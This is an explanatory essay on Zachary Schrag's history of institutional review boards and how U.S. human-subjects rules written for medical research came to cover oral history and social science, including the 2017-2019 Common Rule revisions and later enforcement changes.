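# Zachary Schrag's Ethical Imperialism and the spread of medical ethics review into social science

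## Zachary Schrag, review boards and the question of what counts as research

*Ethical Imperialism* (2010) is a history of research regulation in the United States from 1965 to 2009 by Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University in Virginia. It focuses on institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees at universities and hospitals that must approve research on people before it starts. Many other countries call them research ethics committees. The American system grew out of abuses in medical research, and Schrag set out to explain how it came to cover scholars whose research involves only asking people questions.

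Schrag came to the subject as an interviewer with a grievance. In Townsend and Schrag (2011), an e-mail exchange for the American Historical Association (AHA), he recalled a 1998 graduate seminar on oral history at Columbia University that discussed ethics at length but never mentioned IRBs. When he later joined George Mason and planned more interviews, the university told him to take a standard training course. He was taught there that the Belmont Report, the 1970s statement of principles behind American ethics review, covered all research on human subjects. Schrag read the report and found a footnote in which its drafters declined to make policy on "social experimentation". He began to wonder what, if anything, the system's founders had thought about nonmedical research.

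Schrag looked for the answer mainly in three archives: the files of the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the records of the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report, and the papers of Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who had fought the rules. He expected to find that boards had started to interfere with social science only in the 1990s, through a new reading of old regulations. That was partly true, but he also found that officials had discussed reviewing social science in the mid-1960s and deliberately included it in the late 1970s. He argues that physicians, psychologists and ethicists imposed the rules on fields they did not understand, and that regulators repeatedly asked social scientists for their views and then ignored the unwelcome ones. Schrag readily admits that he was campaigning on the issue before he began researching it, which may have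 biased him, though he did revise his first guess after seeing the archives.

Schrag founded the Institutional Review Blog in December 2006 to "inform the debate over IRB review" in the humanities and social sciences, according to the archive record for Schrag (2014), *Institutional Review Blog*. By February 2017 he had posted about 445,000 words. He wrote then that he saw no reason to close the blog formally but would probably post less. The newest entry on the front page of the Institutional Review Blog (2018) is from 20 July 2018, so it now looks dormant.

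### How a board works

Boards apply a federal regulation, 45 CFR 46. Its core has been called the Common Rule since 1991, when a group of federal agencies adopted it. The regulation rests on the three Belmont principles, and Linda Shopes matches each of them to a procedure in *Oral History, Human Subjects, and Institutional Review Boards*. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who are less able to, which is why boards require informed consent. Beneficence means keeping harm to subjects low and benefit high, so boards weigh harm against benefit. Justice means choosing subjects fairly, which gives boards a reason to look at how a researcher recruits.

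The Common Rule requires a review board to have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A researcher sends the board a consent form and a protocol covering who will take part, what will happen to them, what could go wrong and how the data will be kept. According to the Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), consent must include an explanation of the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits, though a board may waive consent for minimal-risk work that would otherwise be impracticable. Boards can approve or reject a protocol, but Shopes reports that they most often ask for changes.

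How much scrutiny a project gets depends on its category. In full review, the board meets to discuss the protocol. In expedited review, one or more members decide on the board's behalf, typically for minimal-risk work of a kind on a federal list. Exempt projects are research on human subjects but do not need review. Excluded activities fall outside review because the regulation does not count them as research.

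The rules require nothing of exempt researchers, but in practice most have to file an application. Federal officials advised in 1995 that the board, not the researcher, should determine whether a project is exempt. This left oral historians, as Shopes puts it, having "to apply for an exemption from applying to the IRB".

The advice came from the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), which oversaw IRBs until the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) replaced it in 2000. OPRR was part of what is now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), as is OHRP. The office has authority over a university through an assurance, the university's written promise to follow the regulation as a condition of receiving federal money. The Common Rule itself covers only research that a participating agency conducts or supports, but most universities chose to apply it to all research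 by their people, funded or not.

A researcher who skips review therefore answers first to the university. Administrators have held up dissertations over missing approvals, and a board can suspend or terminate its approval of a study. Some established scholars have refused to comply, and Shopes knows of no harm that came to them, though she advises graduate students against trying it. Institutions face the heavier penalty. After serious violations in biomedical research, several major institutions had all their human subjects research suspended, including interviews. Shopes thinks fear of such suspensions made boards "hyper-vigilant". Schrag similarly argues that people are punished for letting a bad study through but hardly ever questioned for blocking a good one.

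### Is an interview research?

A board has a federal claim on a project only if the project meets two definitions. Research is "a systematic investigation" that someone has "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person from whom a researcher obtains information by intervention or interaction, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. (The current text adds biospecimens, such as blood and tissue samples.)

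Suppose a historian records a retired steelworker talking about a strike. The steelworker is alive, and the rule counts any communication between the two as interaction, so the interview clearly meets the second definition. It is harder to tell whether it meets the first. The historian has prepared questions and may well interview others, which looks systematic enough, but the knowledge must also be generalizable. It probably is if the historian wants to explain why strikes fail, but probably not if the aim is to record what this one person did and saw. The same tape could serve both purposes, and the historian may not know in advance which it will serve.

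Even if oral history interviews are research, the older version of the rule exempted most of them. An interview lost its exemption only if the record identified the speaker and disclosure could put that person at risk of legal liability or damage their finances, employability or reputation. Oral historians nearly always identify their speakers, but most speakers say nothing that could harm them in these ways. In 1998 federal officials, meaning to reduce the burden, added oral history to the list for expedited review. This made matters worse, since expedited review is still review, and Shopes says the officials never explained how the same interview could be both exempt from review and subject to expedited review.

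Review boards based their demands of historians on medical models. Some wanted the list of questions beforehand, told interviewers to avoid sensitive topics, or required them to refer speakers to counselling. Schrag once had to report the race and age of everyone he interviewed for a project, which, he told the History News Network, would make sense in a medical study. Historians most resented the demand to keep speakers anonymous and destroy the tapes. Sociologists and anthropologists often promise confidentiality, but oral historians treat the name as part of the evidence, because readers have to know who is speaking to judge the account. They also intend the recording for an archive where others can check it.

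These are practitioners' reports, and nobody in the dispute seems to have counted how often boards made such demands. The risk that worried the boards was real. Shopes concedes that an interview can expose someone to prosecution or ruin a reputation, and that historians consider it their first duty to follow the evidence regardless. The two sides disagree here about what a researcher owes the interviewee, and a better-drafted form would not settle that.

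In 2003 the AHA and the Oral History Association thought they had freed most oral history from board review. OHRP had agreed to a policy statement that most of it fell outside the regulation, on the grounds that historians "do not reach for generalizable principles of historical or social development". Some boards doubted this. When the board at the University of California, Los Angeles asked for clarification, OHRP replied that interviews were still subject to review if the interviewer meant to draw conclusions, inform policy or generalize. Its examples included creating an archive for other researchers to use. After the two associations protested, OHRP also reaffirmed the original statement. Boards could now cite federal authority for either view, and most carried on reviewing. The subtitle of *Historians, OHRP and IRBs looking for common ground on oral history projects* (March 2006) gave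 the historians' answer to whether review was necessary as "no" and OHRP's as "maybe".

Then Schrag noticed that OHRP had its own oral history project. It had interviewed members and staff of the commission behind the Belmont Report and put the interviews on its website. He asked whether an IRB had reviewed the project. Townsend (2007) reproduced OHRP's reply that the interviews were not a systematic investigation or a contribution to generalizable knowledge, because OHRP had "designed [them] merely to preserve a set of individuals' recollections". That is a sensible reading of the definition, but it is hard to reconcile with what OHRP had told Los Angeles, since a public collection of interviews with the founders of a regulatory system is clearly a resource for other researchers. Schrag accepted this reasoning when he interviewed three of the same people for *Ethical Imperialism*, and he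 did not submit the project to his own board.

### The revised rule

HHS opened the whole regulation to revision in 2011 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early call for comment in which it promised, among other things, less "burden, delay, and ambiguity for investigators". A formal proposal followed on 8 September 2015, in which HHS and fifteen other departments and agencies recommended explicitly excluding oral history, noting that the field already had its own code of ethics. Schrag welcomed the narrower scope, but in *NPRM Symposium* he also called the proposal a retreat from 2011, saying it would cut the number of reviews and do little to improve those that remained.

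The final rule came out on 19 January 2017 and was due to take effect a year later. The agencies postponed it twice, finally to 21 January 2019, but during the second delay they let institutions adopt a few "burden-reducing" provisions early, including the new definition of research.

The new definition keeps the old wording and adds a list of activities that the agencies do not consider research. One entry covers "scholarly and journalistic activities", such as oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical scholarship, provided that they "focus directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". In draft guidance of July 2018, OHRP explained that the exclusion depends on whether the purpose is to learn about these individuals or to extend the findings to others, regardless of the person's field. An ethnographer who talks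 to villagers to understand the village is still doing research under the rule, and still needs a board's approval or an exemption.

The steelworker's interview thus falls outside the rule as a life story, but it might not if it is used as evidence about strikes. OHRP had left the matter in roughly the same place after the Los Angeles letter. An OHRP training video from the same summer made the distinction even less clear by placing an interview with one person outside the rule but a project on "specific leaders" inside it. Schrag thought this contradicted the agencies' announcement. OHRP told him the video was an educational tool, not official guidance.

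Schrag assessed the new rule in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* (2017). He said it gave real relief to scholars whose work now fell wholly outside the regulation, but left everyone else with little protection from "arbitrariness and inconsistency". Boards still did not have to base decisions on empirical evidence or share what they learned with one another. The agencies had also dropped what he considered one of the boldest ideas of 2011, a requirement that every institution offer researchers an appeal. He objected to the rule's legal basis as well. Congress had authorised the review of "biomedical and behavioral research" in 1974 without defining "behavioral", and in his view HHS had no statutory power over social science at all. But he saw an opportunity for universities to design lighter procedures for work without federal funding, because the new rule removed the box on the assurance form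 by which they had promised to hold all their research to federal standards. He hoped they would start by letting researchers decide whether their own work was exempt, as in the 1980s.

Most institutions still expect an oral historian to submit an initial form and wait for the board's determination, judging by Larson (2025), *Information about IRBs and Oral History*, an update for the Oral History Association. Some boards look especially hard at graduate students because they assume a dissertation will contain something generalizable. Larson regards this as proper and describes oral history throughout as "exempt". But the federal rule excludes oral history from its definition of research, so there is no federal requirement to ask a board about it. Universities may be stricter than the federal minimum, and it is unsurprising that campus offices confuse the two terms if the field's own association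 does too. Larson offers the piece as an interim report ahead of a fuller survey, so it is better evidence that the practice persists than of how widespread it is.

### The position in 2026

The 2019 text is still in force. HHS (2024) amended it in October 2024, but only to update citations and correct a technical error.

Enforcement has changed much more. HHS abolished its outside advisory committee on research protections on 31 March 2025, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said OHRP had about 10 staff that year, compared with about 40 at full strength. In July HHS dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote. Defino (2025) reported in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that she had wanted to deregulate. One of the projects that stopped when she left bore directly on the oral historians' problem. Klote had been adapting for HHS, largely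 by herself, an online tool already in use at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool asks researchers a series of questions to determine whether a project is research and, if so, whether it is exempt.

The office's caseload shows the effect. OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* list 17 active compliance cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2019, 10 in the same quarter of fiscal 2025 and 3 in the same quarter of fiscal 2026. Complaints about human subjects research rose from 25 to 47 between the last two of those quarters, so the drop in cases probably reflects a shortage of investigators rather than fewer problems. None of this requires a university to relax its own policies.

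HHS is preparing a new revision of the Common Rule. Its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a plan to simplify the rule by clarifying its terms, widening the exemptions for some low-risk research and easing the review of trivial changes to a protocol. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) attacked the plan as a threat to vulnerable subjects on 20 September 2026, when HHS had still not published a proposal. HHS has also promised roundtables on IRB reform as part of Operation TrialBlazer, announced in June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that most of that programme is not yet binding, and its purpose is to speed up clinical trials.

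## How rules written for medical experiments came to cover interviews

Between 1947 and 1966 the NIH's budget grew from $8 million to more than $1 billion, and experiments on people multiplied. Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, starts from the scandals that followed. One researcher fed hepatitis viruses to children at a school for the mentally disabled. Another injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the experiment was or asking their consent. Since 1953 the NIH had required a medical committee to approve risky studies at its own research hospital. In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, imposed a similar arrangement on outside scientists. The Public Health Service, the NIH's parent agency, would fund research on people only if the investigator's judgment was "subject to prior review by his institutional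 associates". The reviewers' tasks included assessing the potential medical benefits.

The Public Health Service also funded some psychology, sociology and anthropology, and the people behind the policy disagreed about whether it should apply to that research. Dael Wolfle, who co-wrote the recommendation that led to the policy, said it was "most assuredly not our intent" to cover surveys and questionnaires. James Shannon, the NIH's director, thought the real trouble came from the behavioural scientist "who probes into the sex life of an insecure person". Both men were looking back, Shannon in a 1971 interview and Wolfle in a December 1980 letter to the cabinet secretary who was about to decide how much social research to exempt. Wolfle therefore had a reason to stress the narrow reading.

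In 1965 Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hearings on invasions of privacy and asked the Public Health Service to make sure that the personality tests and questionnaires it sponsored were voluntary and confidential, but he did not ask for review committees. When the NIH consulted social scientists in June 1966, they acknowledged that research could invade privacy or cause distress, but many doubted that a local committee could judge fields it did not know. The American Sociological Association called the review system "far too weighty and rigid" for most behavioural research. Margaret Mead objected that anthropology had no subjects, only informants who trusted the researcher.

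On 12 December 1966 the Public Health Service announced that the policy covered "investigations in the behavioral and social sciences." It promised that only the riskiest projects would need thorough scrutiny. Formally, the announcement only clarified a condition on grants. In April 1971 the service's parent department, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), applied the condition to all the research it sponsored. Hardly anyone complained, probably because few boards had yet begun to review nonmedical work.

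### The 1974 regulations and the National Commission

In July 1972 the reporter Jean Heller revealed the Tuskegee study. The Public Health Service, which had imposed ethics review on others, had observed syphilis in 399 African American men for forty years without offering them treatment. Congress began to debate bills on medical research, and DHEW officials realised that departmental guidelines would no longer satisfy anyone. Charles McCarthy, a new member of the NIH staff, warned that Congress might set up a separate agency to control human experimentation if the department did not produce something impressive.

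DHEW proposed regulations in October 1973 and received about two hundred comments. Some asked the department to cover only physical risks, or to treat behavioural risks separately. In May 1974 the department's own planning office suggested excluding social science altogether. DHEW issued the final regulations on 30 May anyway. McCarthy later conceded that pressure from Senator Edward Kennedy had made the department skip or rush its usual checks, and he called the result "a set of flawed regulations". According to Richard Tropp, another DHEW official, the department had understood that further negotiation would make the rules suitable for all types of research, but that negotiation never took place.

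The regulations met DHEW's most pressing need, which was to stay in charge when Congress passed the National Research Act a few weeks later. The senators had heard about drugs, surgery and the use of behaviour modification in prisons and mental hospitals, and the act referred to "biomedical and behavioral research". But the department's regulations covered all the research on human subjects that it funded. Ronald Lamont-Havers, who had chaired the department's study group, assumed that the act's narrower wording applied to both the act and the regulations, and in September 1974 he called two references to social science in a draft manual a mistake. DHEW published technical amendments the following March but left the discrepancy between the act and the regulations in place.

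The act also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which wrote the Belmont Report. The 1974 regulations had applied to "subjects at risk". The commission proposed replacing that test with the definitions that boards still use, under which a living person counts as a human subject if a researcher obtains data by interacting with them. The risk of a conversation no longer affected whether the rules covered it, only how closely a board would review it. The phrase "generalizable knowledge" dates from the same work. Schrag found that the commission adopted it mainly to separate medical research from the ordinary treatment of patients, but the later argument over whether oral historians generalise depends on it.

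The commission also wanted any institution that took federal health money to review all its research on people, whoever paid for it. Yet it had barely studied the fields this would bring under review. Every sociologist who testified at its 1977 hearings either had reservations about review or opposed it. The commission's own staff sociologist pointed out that it was extending the regulations to educational research it had not examined in any detail. Its main concession was to allow expedited review of low-risk surveys and interviews, but how this would work was unclear because the 1974 regulations required a decision by the full board.

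### Three disagreements in 1979

By then McCarthy was director of OPRR, which had to turn the commission's proposals into regulations. In the spring of 1979, lawyers in the department's Office of the General Counsel challenged the health agencies over surveys, interviews and observation.

They disagreed first about how dangerous such research was. Peter Hamilton, the deputy general counsel, thought that most surveys were innocuous and that boards would waste time looking for the rare harmful one when they should be examining riskier experiments. He wanted to exclude all anonymous surveys and any that avoided sensitive topics such as sex, drugs and crime. Gerald Klerman, who ran the federal agency for mental health and drug abuse, replied that a leak about someone's mental illness or childhood behaviour could stigmatise that person for life. The NIH added that disclosure could damage a person's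 job prospects, credit or family relationships. Neither Klerman nor the NIH named a project that had done such harm, but Klerman did report that his agency's reviewers had found weak protection of confidentiality in proposals.

Even if confidentiality was a real problem, lighter requirements aimed at breaches of confidentiality might have been enough without board review, as the lawyers suggested. The health agencies insisted that only a board could check a project's ethics, consent procedures and data handling together, but they gave no example of a board that had prevented harm in a survey. The lawyers' alternative was also untried, so the department was choosing with hardly any evidence about either remedy.

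The third dispute was over what Congress had authorised. The act required institutions to have a board "to review biomedical and behavioral research". On Hamilton's literal reading, a board had to review such projects but did not need the power to approve them, and the requirement did not cover other kinds of research. Congress could have written "all human subjects research" if it had wanted to. The NIH's director admitted that the lawyers' draft would best "fulfill the literal requirements of the Act" but preferred what he called a reasonable interpretation, which covered social science and projects the department did not fund. He also complained that the lawyers rather than the Public Health Service were drafting "health related regulations".

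The department's lawyers and its health agencies were closer than their competing proposals suggest. Schrag found nobody in the department who wanted boards to review interviews and surveys unrelated to health or crime. Klerman himself proposed exempting history, journalism, market research and opinion polls where the threat to privacy was minimal. In August 1979 the department published both sides' proposed exemptions for public comment. Alternative A, the lawyers' version, exempted anonymous research and research on topics that were not sensitive. Alternative B, from the health agencies, listed the kinds of work that would be exempt.

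### Pattullo's formula and the 1981 rules

The most prominent critic was Ithiel de Sola Pool of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1975 MIT's board had forbidden a part-time assistant professor to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. Pool saw this as an attack on free speech and on the idea of a university, and campaigned against the existing regulations and the new proposals.

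Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's review board, joined him. Pattullo favoured review where subjects could not protect their own interests, but proposed that research on legally competent people should need no prior review unless it involved deceit, "intrusion upon the subject's person", or the withholding of resources that people needed or were used to. The test depended on what a researcher did to someone, not on the topic. A frank interview with a drug dealer would go ahead without review, while a blood test or an experiment that misled its subjects would go to a board. Pattullo accepted that social research had humiliated and outraged people, but thought that society had long ago decided to bear that kind of harm as "the necessary price for a free society".

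By November 1979, twelve scholarly and educational associations had endorsed a proposal to write the formula into the regulations. About 85 percent of those who commented on the two lists preferred Alternative A. A new President's Commission on research ethics held hearings in July 1980 and recommended broader exemptions than either list. But unlike Pattullo, it wanted boards to keep reviewing interviews in which an identifiable person could face prosecution or lose a job if their answers became known. Pattullo thought an informed adult could accept such a risk without a committee's permission.

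After Ronald Reagan won the presidency, Patricia Roberts Harris, the outgoing secretary of what had become HHS, decided to issue no new regulations during the transition. McCarthy got around this by presenting the rules as deregulation. He said they would free about 80 percent of research from review, but Schrag could find no basis for that figure in the files. In a 2004 interview for OHRP's oral history project, McCarthy recalled telling Reagan's team that the new rules were less strict than the old: "Of course, they weren't, but they looked like they were". He had put the words "Diminished Regulations" in the title for Harris, expecting that nobody would read further in the last weeks of an administration.

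McCarthy's memos from 1980 support this damaging admission, but it seems less true of interviews than of the regulations as a whole. The rules Harris signed on 13 January 1981 exempted a survey or interview unless it met all three of these conditions: the record identified the speaker, disclosure could expose the speaker to legal liability or damage their finances or employability, and the research dealt with sensitive aspects of the speaker's own behaviour, such as drug use. All interviews with public officials were exempt. HHS also limited compulsory review to research that it funded, because its general counsel now found no clear mandate in the act for wider review. Schrag himself estimates that only a handful of social science projects a year would automatically have needed review.

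The American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart". Pool was grateful for the exemptions, but he warned that universities would keep applying one policy to all research, whoever funded it. He urged scholars to press for Pattullo's formula in their universities' assurances to the government.

### How the exemptions eroded

Pool soon turned out to be right about the assurances. Within months McCarthy announced that OPRR would distribute model assurances encouraging universities to apply federal standards to unfunded research. By 1985 Pattullo estimated that most universities had signed one. HHS had not changed the regulation, but these universities had promised to do more than it required.

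In October 1983 McCarthy began chairing a committee to write a common policy for all the federal agencies that sponsored research on people. The committee consisted entirely of federal employees and held no hearings. Its 1986 draft removed, without explanation, the condition about sensitive aspects of the speaker's own behaviour. Interviews had lost their exemption only when all three conditions applied, so removing one brought more interviews under review. For example, an engineer might tell a sociologist, on the record, that her employer ignores safety rules. Disclosure could hurt her chances of future work, but she has revealed nothing sensitive about her own conduct. This interview was exempt under the 1981 rule but not under the new wording.

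After receiving comments, the committee also added damage to "reputation" to the list of harms, despite an objection from the Agency for International Development, which sponsored social research. One critic complained that the term was subjective, and it gives a cautious board wide discretion. The rule took effect on 18 June 1991 as the Common Rule. The committee had deleted 28 words and added two. Pool had died in 1984, and no one had taken over his campaign.

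The archival record is thinnest here. When Schrag asked for the committee's papers under the Freedom of Information Act, the government replied that it had none. He relied instead on published notices and an interview with Joan Porter, who told him that the committee's only real task with the exemptions was to tidy the grammar. The committee may have meant to bring interviews back under review, or it may not have noticed how much it was changing.

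The surviving exemptions did not specify who should decide whether a study qualified. In 1979 the general counsel's office had intended researchers to decide for themselves. It had considered the risk of abuse but concluded that checking every claim might be hard to distinguish from the review it was supposed to replace. DHEW never published this interpretation, however, and in the early 1980s some boards began to demand applications. Richard Louttit of the National Science Foundation, who had helped draft the 1981 rules, called such policies "contradictory". As late as 1988 HHS told a correspondent that each institution could choose its own procedure.

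In 1995, OPRR ended that flexibility in practice with a letter advising institutions not to let researchers exempt themselves. The advice was defensible, since researchers benefit from finding their own work exempt, and OPRR's staff believed some institutions were misreading the categories. But the office presented no evidence that misreading was common, asked for no public comment and did not study the effect on social science.

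### The suspensions of 1998 to 2001

In June 1998 the inspector general of HHS warned that "the effectiveness of IRBs is in jeopardy". Boards had too much work and too few resources, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). OPRR was already examining Duke University's medical center, and in a letter of 10 May 1999 it stopped the center from enrolling human subjects. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), the board did not properly re-examine continuing projects, and its members included the director and assistant director of the university's grants office, who had a conflict of interest. OPRR had also told Duke that its research was too much for one board. Within a year OPRR and the Food and Drug Administration had between them halted some or all clinical research at seven other centers.

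OPRR's successor, OHRP, took its best-known action at Johns Hopkins University in the summer of 2001, after a healthy 24-year-old volunteer died in an asthma experiment. In a letter of 19 July, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that neither the investigators nor the board had obtained published evidence, available from a routine search, linking the inhaled drug hexamethonium to lung damage. Hopkins's boards did not discuss most new protocols at their meetings, and the medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP suspended the assurance that covered the medical school, the nursing school and the hospitals. Four days later it approved a plan to correct the problems and resume research, as PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001) reported.

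These were failures in the review of medical experiments. At both Hopkins and Duke, regulators thought the boards had more research than they could handle, much as Hamilton had feared in 1979. Universities could have taken low-risk work away from the boards. Instead, according to Schrag (2011) in *The case against ethics review in the social sciences*, they tightened controls on scholars in every discipline. He does not document the connection in that paper, and the anthropologist Carolyn Fluehr-Lobban had reported in 1994 that boards were starting to review even small individual projects. The suspensions probably sped up a tightening that had already begun.

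### Does "mission creep" fit?

Critics often call this history mission creep, meaning that a review system has spread to work without the risks it was set up to control. The term appears in the subtitle of the Illinois White Paper, which C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues produced at the University of Illinois in the mid-2000s. They wanted to remove some activities from review altogether, especially journalism and ethnography. According to *Mission creep*, a news report on the paper, many of them had served on review boards and did not see this as an attack on the boards. They complained that boards were spending effort on work that did not need it.

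The phrase "mission creep" implies that there was once a narrower mission. White's *Institutional Review Board mission creep* describes that mission as "to protect federally funded biomedical research subjects from physical harm". If that was the mission, it lasted about ten months, from Stewart's announcement in February 1966 to the clarification in December. The sociologist Laura Stark argues that officials meant to regulate social and behavioural researchers from the start. Schrag agrees that this was no accident, but says that the officials did think about social science, "just not very hard". In *Regulated Research*, a review of *Ethical Imperialism* for the American Association of University Professors, the Columbia anthropologist Ellen Marakowitz also concludes that the inclusion of social science was haphazard. She serves on a review board and is more willing than Schrag to defend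 it.

Mission creep better describes what happened after 1981. HHS had publicly promised to leave most social science alone, but officials weakened that promise through a model form, a revised subparagraph and a letter of advice. Each step was deliberate, though none involved a public decision to resume reviewing interviews.

The officials' reasons for keeping social science under review at all are harder to establish. In 1983 McCarthy said he had been concerned about scandals such as the sociologist Laud Humphreys's covert study of men who had sex in public restrooms. Schrag found no mention of that study in the memos McCarthy wrote while drafting the rules, and Pattullo's formula would have left deceptive research under review anyway. Schrag credits the officials with a sincere concern for privacy but also accuses them of "bureaucratic turf-grabbing". The NIH director's complaint about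 the lawyers supports the accusation. Klerman's offer to give up review of history, journalism and opinion polling fits it less well, because he made it before the public had been asked.

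## The case against reviewing social science, and the replies

The history of ethics review cannot settle whether interviews need it, because officials can do a sensible thing for poor reasons. Schrag took on that question in his 2011 article, after five years of collecting complaints on his blog. He argued that social scientists had seldom done serious harm, that boards judged their work badly and by the wrong principles, that review itself did damage, and that better protections existed. He said a reader could begin to doubt the system without accepting every complaint.

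Some of these complaints are more fundamental than others. A university can fix a lack of expertise by appointing better board members, but that is of little use if there was hardly any harm to prevent. In *Response to Schrag* (2012), Jennings similarly separates whether committees are justified at all from how well they work. He thinks they can be justified because they improve researchers' conduct and reduce wrongs. Nicholls and colleagues, replying in the same journal in *Social science and ethics review* (2012), considered the problem one of practice rather than principle, though they agreed with Schrag that empirical evidence of any benefit was lacking.

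### Few recorded injuries

In 1976 the national commission behind the Belmont Report ordered a survey of review boards' work, covering 2,039 research projects. Schrag found that three of those projects reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed a subject. The survey classed 729 projects as behavioural, a category ranging from psychological experiments to anthropological fieldwork, and four of these reported harmful effects. Stuart Plattner, an anthropologist who handled human subjects questions at the National Science Foundation from 1993 to 2006, never learned of anyone harmed by anthropological research. He accepted that fieldwork could be dangerous, and remembered a researcher who proposed to work in a part of Mexico recently torn by violence and had no idea of the risks to the people interviewed. But he judged the probability of harm to be very low.

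Plattner and the commission could easily have missed injuries. A villager whose neighbours learn a secret from a published study is unlikely to write to the National Science Foundation. And since the commission was studying boards, most of the projects in its survey had presumably been through review already. McCarthy, the official who steered the 1981 rules through, credited the boards, writing in a December 1980 memo that the "paucity of documented abuses" was "due to the success of our policy". Schrag likens this reasoning to crediting a rock with keeping tigers out of an American town.

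His better evidence comes from research that no board had reviewed. In 1979 officials in McCarthy's own department found that most of the federal government's surveys went ahead without board review, and they saw "no evidence of any adverse consequences". Boards also left much social research unreviewed in the 1980s, yet the officials who narrowed the exemptions in 1991 cited no wave of abuses. This is weak evidence that unreviewed research was safe, because nobody was looking hard for harm in either case, but McCarthy had even less evidence that boards were preventing harm.

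Social scientists have wronged people. Besides Laud Humphreys's covert study, Schrag discusses the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who studied an Irish village in 1974 and 1975. Her book suggested that adult brothers and sisters who lived together had "incestual preoccupations and anxieties", and the villagers were still angry when she returned twenty years later. The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh studied the underground earnings of people in a Chicago housing project and naively showed some of his notes to two powerful residents, who used them to extort money from their neighbours.

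A board might have helped in some of these cases. It could have objected to Humphreys's deceit, and Venkatesh might have been more careful if he'd had to write down beforehand who would see his notes. It is harder to see what a board could have done about Scheper-Hughes, since the offence came from conclusions she had not yet reached when she arrived.

Laura Stark, who holds that officials meant the rules to cover social research from the outset, objects to counting injuries at all. In *Victims in Our Own Minds?* (2007) she argues that the rules protected people's right not to be studied, even when everyone thought the study harmless. Lawmakers and activists of the 1960s objected to psychological tests whose results correlated closely with a white middle-class upbringing, and to strangers asking about sex and religion. An NIH lawyer wrote that "only the individual with all his ignorance,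 superstitions and foibles" could decide whether to take part. On this view, a researcher who studies someone without consent wrongs that person even if no injury follows.

That is a serious answer to the 1976 figures, but it is a better argument for consent than for committees. An adult who does not want to give an interview can usually decline, and a board that forbids the interview takes away the choice that the lawyer wanted the individual to make. Stark also found in the archives that federal officials had a less lofty motive, which was to shift responsibility for the researchers they funded onto universities. Jack Katz points out in *Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship* (2007) that, whatever the founders intended, boards have changed how they interpret the rules, overwhelmingly to cover more research.

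### Window tinting and suicide bombers

The anthropologist Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers about what had led them to terrorism. The chair of his review board was an expert on, among other things, how window tinting and defoggers affect drivers' vision. The board objected that prisoners cannot freely consent to research, and that the interviews might put terrorists still at large at risk of arrest.

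Schrag tells this as a story about expertise, and the chair's field makes it memorable. But a board of terrorism scholars might also have worried about prisoners' consent, because prisons are coercive. The objection about arrests is odder, but it follows from a rule that treats exposing anyone to criminal liability as a harm to be avoided. Atran accepted that his research raised ethical problems. He complained that the board gave too little weight to preventing bombings, which is a dispute about values as much as knowledge.

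More recent researchers describe another motive. VOX-Pol's *Catch 22*, on the study of online extremism, reports that concern for "institutional reputation" has crept into ethics review. These researchers want their universities to help keep them safe, but they worry that asking for help will get their projects stopped. Universities have some reason to worry about their reputations. *Ethical committee frameworks and processes used to evaluate humanities research require reform* cites a British controversy of 2022 in which politicians attacked higher education for allowing unethical research and the journal *Qualitative Research* issued a retraction.

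The evidence that boards disagree with one another is more systematic, and some of it comes from Stark. Schrag cites her doctoral thesis, in which 18 board chairs received the same proposal and responded in dramatically different ways. Stark also observed three university boards and saw members misunderstand research methods, overestimate risks and count spelling mistakes against a proposal. Atran concluded that the boards' judgments cannot be valid if the boards cannot agree.

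Stark disagrees. She found that boards develop what she calls local precedents, so each board's decisions match its own earlier ones even when they differ from another university's. She also saw members use their discretion to help a researcher. On one board, a psychologist urged his colleagues to stretch the rules for an investigator he considered very conscientious. This is a fair defence of a board whose members know the applicant, but it doesn't help researchers who need approval from several universities at once. Stark agrees that such studies run into serious problems.

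She offers local remedies. Some universities recruited their boards' fiercest critics as members, moved reviews of low-risk research into academic departments, or invited researchers to meetings about their own projects. A statisician who joined one board to "set these people straight" told her he had ended up compromising more than his colleagues did.

### Research that ought to hurt someone

According to Jessee's review in the *Oral History Review* (2011), Schrag took his title from the ethicist Albert Jonsen, who used "ethical imperialism" to mean imposing one field's rules on another. Harm to the subject may be a proper result of social research, whereas injury to a patient in a drug trial is always bad. Schrag's example is Huw Beynon, who observed a Ford factory without permission and saw managers demand that the men keep working near a colleague's corpse. Publishing that could well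 harm the company. In another case, a review board stopped public health researchers from buying single cigarettes to find out which shops were selling them illegally.

Rules that protect a group can also silence people inside it. Canada's 1998 policy required researchers to get a band council's approval before interviewing Aboriginal people, so a dissident needed the consent of political opponents to talk to a scholar. Sleat argues more generally in *Obligations to Participants and Society in Social Science Research* that principles designed to protect participants may keep social science from doing its critical work.

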